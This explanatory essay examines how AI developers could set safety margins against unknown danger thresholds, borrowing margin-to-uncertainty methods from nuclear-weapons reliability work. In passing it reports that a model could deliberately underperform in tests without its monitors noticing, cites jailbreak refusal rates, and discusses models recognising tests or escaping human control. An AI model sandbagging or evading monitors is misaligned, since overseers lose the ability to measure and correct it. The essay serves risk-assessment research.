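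Under the current version of the threshold, AI would have to double the speed of progress. METR's October assessment allows a rough comparison. METR estimated that capabilities were growing about twice as fast as before and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone had raised the speed to about 1.8 times its earlier rate:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

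That is 10 percent below the threshold. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Even if the 80 percent is exact, those figures give a range of about 1.2 to 2.6 for AI's share, and the threshold is well inside it.

Anthropic and METR also use different baselines. Anthropic compares the speed with 2018 to 2024, whereas METR used March 2024 to October 2025. If progress had already accelerated in 2024, METR's estimate would correspond to a larger speed-up under Anthropic's definition. A finding that AI has not doubled the speed of research therefore depends heavily on the comparison period and on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

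Anthropic's later claim to have met the threshold relied on expectations about future models. This approach can allow an earlier decision than testing existing models would, but the decision then depends on a forecast instead of a doubtful measurement.

### "Cannot rule out" as a margin

When a developer acts because it cannot rule out a threshold, it is using a margin without stating the size. Suppose it estimates a model's capability as *M* and thinks the true level could be higher by as much as *U*. It cannot rule out the threshold *T* when

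*M* + *U* ≥ *T*

so it acts once the model is within a distance *U* of the threshold. If the tests are poor, *U* is large and the safeguards arrive earlier.

The weakness is that the developer decides how large *U* is. A company that becomes more confident in its tests will act later, and outsiders can't check whether the confidence is justified. OpenAI's decisions on two models show how much room this leaves for judgement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the company acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. It responded with stronger safeguards and a phased release, but still rated the model below Critical. With ChatGPT agent, doubt had been enough for OpenAI to raise the rating. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how much doubt should lead to a higher rating.

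Supporters see acting without proof as the main strength of the approach. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. An unnecessary High rating mostly means that some legitimate requests are refused, whereas failing to give a needed one could contribute to an attack. The developer also doesn't have to defend a precise figure that nobody could verify, such as Anthropic's factor of six. Opus 4 is the best example of the approach because Anthropic had the safeguards ready at release.

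This defence assumes that adequate safeguards for the next level exist. They may not exist at the highest level, in which case the cautious response is to stop development or keep the model from users. OpenAI took some of these precautions with Astra. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused certain training for two weeks, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. It then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model.

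The published results show how much depends on that judgement. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would get past the model's own refusals at least once 59 percent of the time:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

An attacker would still face OpenAI's other safeguards, including software that screens answers and checks on suspicious accounts. Four outside companies looked for ways around the full set, and none found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with attacks and says it has addressed them.

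With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate an attack on a known flaw, compared with 92 percent under the less restricted access OpenAI gives to approved security workers. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, which makes both the safeguards and the capability estimates less certain.

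Anthropic and OpenAI released every model discussed here that they had given a precautionary rating. Their doubts determined which safeguards each model received and sometimes delayed its release. Critical is OpenAI's highest cyber rating, so even a much more capable successor to Astra could not receive a higher one.

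## What a margin means when the danger threshold is unknown

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not calculate how likely it was that the model had crossed it. The weapons laboratories' method would express this doubt as a ratio of margin to uncertainty. To use it, an AI developer needs an estimate of the danger threshold and of how wrong that estimate could be. The method also depends on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI models, although they roughly hold for warheads.

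### Which of the weapons method's assumptions carry over

Warheads keep the same design for decades, and Raboin notes that designers tried to build the stockpile to the same specifications as the devices they had tested. An AI model is even more stable in one way, because its weights don't age and every copy is identical. It has no manufacturing differences, which are usually the largest uncertainty in a warhead. But users keep finding new tools and methods for the same weights, and developers replace the model within months.

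The laboratories also have an archive of full nuclear tests, including some that failed. Nobody has deliberately run a catastrophic AI attack from start to finish, so the nearest equivalent is a short list of real break-ins, which caused much less harm. Capability forecasts had no track record either when Barnett and Thiergart wrote *Declare and Justify* (2024), on the assumptions behind AI testing. They warned that there might be too few generations of models before a dangerous one to build up a record. A few forecasts have since come due, and some were off by more than a factor of two.

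Most of the physics behind warhead simulations is well established, though the simulations contain adjustable factors. No comparable theory links a model's training to the particular skills it gains. Barnett and Thiergart quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called predicting a new model's abilities "a fun guessing game".

Even though the physics of warheads is known, Eardley and colleagues could not tell how much a warhead's performance depends on chance, as the weather does, and they thought chance might set the ultimate limit on its reliability. An AI model's results also vary, but this variation helps an attacker who can try again.

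Raboin's ratio covers one failure mode along one variable, and he says that several failure modes, or interactions between them, require a different or modified method. AI misuse rarely depends on only one variable. OpenAI found that severe cyberattacks had required three skills, but a model with two may be dangerous if a human expert supplies the third. The danger threshold is then a boundary across many combinations of skills, users and defences, and a model may be close to it in one direction and far from it in another. A single scale works better for a narrow harm, such as breaking into one type of network.

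The weapons formula usually treats errors as independent. That assumption can be doubtful even for warheads, if several estimates come from the same simulation. For AI, it is easy to imagine errors that share a cause. For example, a better way of coordinating helper agents could bring out hidden capability, speed up research on the next model and let less skilled attackers succeed.

Unlike a warhead, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that how much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse by people, testers only have to elicit the abilities that attackers could elicit. Unless the model is stolen, testers can have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version that rarely refuses. If the danger is a model that pursues its own goals,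 testers would have to find its true limit, because it might use abilities that no person had managed to elicit.

### The threshold as a probability distribution

Raboin's formula already allows for an uncertain threshold by giving it an average and a standard deviation. An AI developer could do the same in doublings. Suppose the danger threshold is 5 doublings above the measured level, hidden capability is 1 ± 1 and growth before the next assessment is 1.5 ± 0.5. All these figures are invented, and each number after the ± sign is one standard deviation of a normal distribution. The margin is

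5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 doublings

or a factor of just under 6.

If the developer knows the threshold to within ± 0.5, the combined uncertainty is

√(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.22

The ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.04, and the chance that the model crosses the threshold before the next assessment is about 2 percent. If the developer knows the threshold only to within ± 3, the combined uncertainty is

√(1² + 0.5² + 3²) = 3.20

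The ratio drops to 0.78 and the chance of crossing the danger threshold rises to about 22 percent, although the model, the test results and every best estimate have not changed.

To get back to 2 percent, the developer would need a margin of about 6.5 doublings, or a factor of roughly 90. It can't move the threshold, so it would have to act four doublings earlier, when the model was one sixteenth as capable.

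The 22 percent mostly describes the developer's uncertainty about where a single threshold lies, so it does not mean that 22 out of 100 such models would cross it. If the estimated threshold is far too high, every model built to the same margin may be dangerous, and building several does not spread the risk.

Much of the risk may also come from the chance that the model has already crossed the threshold. Before any growth, the expected distance to the threshold is 4 doublings. If the threshold is known only to within ± 3 doublings, there is about a 10 percent chance that the model has already crossed it, which is nearly half of the total risk. If the threshold is known to within ± 0.5, that chance falls to about 0.02 percent.

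The chance of crossing the threshold also depends on what "± 3" means. If the experts who supplied it meant a range they were 90 percent sure of, the standard deviation would be about 1.8, and the chance would be 12 percent instead of 22.

Two percent is high by the standards of other industries. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects risk targets from these industries, including a yearly chance of one in 10,000 for damage to the core of a US nuclear reactor. Core damage is a reasonable comparison because, like crossing a danger threshold, it makes a disaster possible but not certain. To reach one in 10,000 per assessment period, the developer would need a margin of 4.6 doublings if it knew the threshold to ± 0.5 doublings. If it knew the threshold only to ± 3, it would need 11.9 doublings, a factor of about 3,800.

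### What long tails and shared errors add

These results assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The table shows the chance of crossing under other assumptions, with the margin still at 2.5 doublings.

| Assumption about the errors | Threshold ± 0.5 | Threshold ± 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | 2% | 22% |
| Normal, with hidden capability and growth rising together | 6% | 23% |
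| Normal, with all three errors combining in the worst direction | 11% | 29% |
| Lorentzian and independent | 21% | 34% |

The third row adds the three errors in full, which Eardley and colleagues give as the more cautious way to combine them. In the last row, each figure after the ± sign is the half-width of a Lorentzian, the long-tailed curve that they used as a warning. With a threshold known only to ± 3, a developer would need a margin of about 70 doublings to bring the figure in that row down to 2 percent, and no developer could keep a margin that large.

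A wrong assumption about whether errors are shared matters most when a developer thinks it knows the threshold well. When the threshold is uncertain by ± 3, the risk is already high, and shared errors add only a few percentage points. At ± 0.5, they can make the risk five times as large.

A small chance that the estimate is completely wrong has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an easier route to the same harm, which nobody has thought of, puts the threshold 4 doublings lower. With the original threshold known to ± 0.5, the chance of crossing rises from 2 to about 6 percent, and the overlooked route accounts for more than two-thirds of that. More precise work on the known route would barely help. Raboin points out that manufacturers can cut off part of a distribution's tail by rejecting bad parts, but developers have no similar way to screen out a route they haven't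 thought of.

Expert error can also produce the long tail. Eardley and colleagues recall that NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, at least a thousand times lower than the actual rate of between 1 and 2 percent. They attribute the error to experts ignoring risks they knew about, not to unknown physics.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object that the ratio only expresses an opinion, however precise it looks, because the ± 3 has no basis in measurement. Nobody can sample danger thresholds as engineers sample detonators, so one expert may choose ± 0.5 and another ± 3. Moving the centre of the estimate from 5 doublings to 3 would raise the chance of crossing from 22 to 44 percent, and no test of the model could show which centre was right.

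The weapons programme once accepted a similar objection. According to Raboin, its annual reports to the Defense Department originally gave a confidence level with each weapon's reliability, but stopped doing so in the mid-1960s. A report he quotes explains that there was no sound statistical way to measure the uncertainty in subjective judgements, and that it was better not to imply that this uncertainty had been measured.

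Barnett and Thiergart make the related objection that a model's failure on a test puts no upper limit on its ability. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer that wrote "1 ± 1" for hidden capability after the first result would have had no grounds for the upper limit of that range.

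They also doubt that a buffer gives warning. It can do so only if a model shows milder abilities well before it becomes dangerous, but the gap between the two may be small, or one underlying improvement may produce both kinds of ability at once. In that case no trigger is low enough. The evidence from cyberattacks is more encouraging, since OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol produce parts of attacks in June 2026 and did not raise the alarm about GPT-6 Astra until August. But two months is a short warning, and one case can't show that other dangers will follow the same order.

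Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares connect the unknown threshold to the size of the stakes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a university sports stand in 1942. A chain reaction sustains itself when each generation of neutrons is at least as large as the one before. If the ratio between generations exceeds about 100.65 percent, the reaction grows too fast for anyone to control. Fermi raised the ratio to 100.06 percent, let the radioactivity double every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, and then shut the reactor down.

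Fermi's reactor had no containment building, and its margin was tiny by most engineering standards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it was safe because Fermi understood the process and had predicted its behaviour. In the terms of the weapons method, his uncertainty was smaller than his margin. They think nobody understands AI even a fraction as well, so a much larger margin for AI could be less safe.

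They also invent a dialogue in which one speaker sees no reason to worry while scientists still disagree about where the danger starts. The other replies that the disagreement is a reason to worry more. The worked example supports the second speaker, since the chance of crossing the threshold rose from 2 to 22 percent only because the threshold was less certain. Greater uncertainty about the threshold raises this chance whenever the best estimate of the threshold is above the model's expected capability.

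Good theory did not always protect nuclear scientists either. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times the expected yield because the designers thought one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. Overlooking one reaction caused an error of about 1.6 doublings, in a field with far better theory than AI has.

Sceptics also argue that there may be no chance to recover from a first mistake. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's comparison with space missions. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars, so they find out whether they prepared for everything when the craft enters the atmosphere. If it crashes, they can build another, but a superintelligent AI that escaped human control might leave nobody able to try again.

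This argument is much stronger for some dangers than others. Models broke into real organisations in 2026, and the companies were able to change their rules afterwards. For misuse, a developer can also test a finished model and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model could cause a disaster during training or internal use, before anyone has finished testing it. Engineers normally learn from earlier crossings that their margins are too small, but a developer can't improve its estimate this way if the first crossing would be irreversible.

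The sceptics are not fully independent of each other, because Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Thiergart worked when they wrote their papers. Kraus (2025) is less convinced, and in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* treats important parts of the book's argument as open. But the problem with the ± 3 applies even to a developer who doesn't expect extinction.

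### Distance from a model already in use

When the danger threshold is unknown, a developer can instead measure how far a model is from one that seems safe. The European Code allows this and calls the second model a "safe reference model". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most serious risks, requires the developer to know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour and to have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, dates the chapter's release to 10 July 2025, so a model on the market before then meets this last condition without an assessment.

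A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer has to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. It can then skip the independent outside tests that the Code otherwise requires.

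Toxicologists start from a similar point, the no-effect level, the highest dose at which an experiment finds no harm. They divide it by uncertainty factors, commonly ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.5. Toxicologists don't need to know exactly which dose would harm a person, because they set the limit below a dose that appeared safe.

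AI developers usually want to extrapolate upward, from a model that appears safe to a more capable one. The Code lets a reference model justify at most a minor step in that direction, so its rule works like a no-effect level with an uncertainty factor close to one. The rule is useful for a company that releases a smaller or cheaper model, but it can't establish a margin for a model much more capable than any earlier one.

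Ordinary use is also much weaker evidence than an experiment with known doses. If catastrophes happened at random at a constant rate, a year without one would rule out only rates above about three a year, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one per century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Proof that the present model was still below the threshold would be valuable. In the worked example with the threshold known to ± 3, it would cut the chance of crossing from 22 to about 13 percent.

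The comparison fails if the new model is more dangerous in a way that the benchmarks don't measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none covering the evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Two models with equal scores could differ greatly in these abilities. The reference model may also become unsafe as attackers find better tools. If it no longer qualifies as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped.

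### A necessary task that the model cannot do

An inability argument replaces the danger threshold with the threshold for an easier task. Testers look for a task that every route to the harm requires, then show that the model can't do it. If the task is necessary, the danger threshold can't be lower than the capability level needed to do it. Suppose that level is exactly 5 doublings above the measured one, with the same hidden capability and growth as before. The model then has about a 1 percent chance of reaching that level before the next assessment, and its chance of reaching the danger threshold is no higher, however uncertain the threshold's position.

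The margin here is how far the model is from being able to do the task, and it protects people only if the model must do that task for the harm to occur. An attacker may find another route, or have a human accomplice or a specialised program do the part that the model can't. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model acting by itself might use methods that no person would consider. A model that narrowly fails at several component skills might also learn the skills it lacks while it works.

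Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure how much confidence such an argument deserves. They took a small part of an inability argument about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

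With 95 percent confidence in each component, confidence in the whole argument would be only about 70 percent. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3 percent confidence in each component, especially for judgements about the future. A complete argument would have more components, and with fifty of them, 99.3 percent confidence in each would again give about 70 percent overall.

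A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 30 percent chance that the argument is wrong is not a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the argument's components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could be more reliable than one. If two arguments each had an 80 percent chance of being sound and their errors were independent, there would be only a 4 percent chance that both were unsound.

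To make the estimates repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the role of the experts who assign the probabilities. Outsiders could then rerun the procedure and question the reasoning behind the estimates. But a procedure can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeatability alone does not justify the 99.3 percent figure.

### A line set by convention

Regulators can also choose a line because it is easy to check, as with the European line of 10²⁵ computing operations. A model trained with half that amount is one doubling below the line. If developers then learn to get the same results from half the computation, a new model one doubling below the line will be as capable as a model at the line used to be, even though its official margin is the same.

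The line can also become too strict, because a fixed amount of computation can come to include many models far behind the best ones. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter assumed its rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and asked the Commission to update the line or add other criteria.

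Conventions work better in fields with long records. US aviation rules require a safety factor of 1.5 on the largest loads an aircraft is expected to meet. For drug impurities that may damage DNA, Zamalloa-Chion lists an international limit of 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000. Neither rule requires finding the point of failure separately for every aircraft or chemical, because experience with many others supports the figure, but no such record supports the European line.

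The margin to a threshold set by convention measures how close a developer is to triggering a legal or agreed duty. It fails as a safety margin when technology changes faster than regulators revise the threshold. It can still help companies and governments act at the same time, and even Barnett and Thiergart see value in using test results as shared reference points for such decisions.

### What a rough margin can still do

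People can defend rough estimates while conceding that the numbers are uncertain. *Measurement Without Validity* criticises the false precision of current AI tests but accepts that they show a direction. Raboin likewise sees the weapons ratio's simplicity as its advantage, even though the ratio leaves out failure modes and interactions.

A rough calculation can show which uncertainty matters most. In the worked example with the threshold known to ± 3, perfect knowledge of hidden capability and growth would reduce the chance of crossing it only from 22 to 20 percent. Locating the threshold to within ± 1 would reduce that chance to about 5 percent. If these inputs were realistic, a developer should spend its next research budget on studying how attacks succeed and what stops them, rather than on more precise tests of the model.

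A margin can also help rank dangers, but a ranking by margin alone is reliable only if the uncertainties are of similar size. Suppose a model has a margin of 1 doubling for cyberattacks and 2.5 for biological weapons. If the developer knows both thresholds to ± 3 doublings, the chances of crossing them are 38 and 22 percent, so cyberattacks rank first. If it knows the cyber threshold to ± 0.5 doublings instead, the chance for cyberattacks falls to 21 percent, and biological weapons rank slightly higher. Eardley and colleagues gave a similar warning about comparing ratios for different weapons.

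Writing down the numbers also exposes the assumptions behind them. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible probabilities, but thought the attempt improved the argument. An outside expert can ask why the developer chose ± 0.5, or why it assumed that no other route to the harm exists. Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review them. Unlike the more optimistic defenders, they would stop development if the justification is weak.

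A developer can sometimes decide whether to add safeguards even when the probability of crossing the threshold is disputed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that the evidence an assessor requires should depend on how severe and reversible an error would be and on what the alternatives are. Suppose that crossing the threshold would certainly cause the harm and that safeguards would certainly prevent it. At a 2 percent chance of crossing, the safeguards are worth adding if the harm would cost more than 50 times as much as they do. At 22 percent, the harm would have to cost only about five times as much. If it would cost 1,000 times as much, the developer should add the safeguards under either estimate.

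The same reasoning makes it much harder to justify leaving the safeguards out. If the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguards, the chance of crossing the threshold would have to be below 0.1 percent. With the threshold known only to within ±3 doublings, the margin would have to be nearly 10 doublings, or a factor of almost 1,000, even if the errors are independent and normally distributed. With a margin that large, the estimated chance of crossing depends mainly on the shape of the distribution's tail, which the developer has had to assume.
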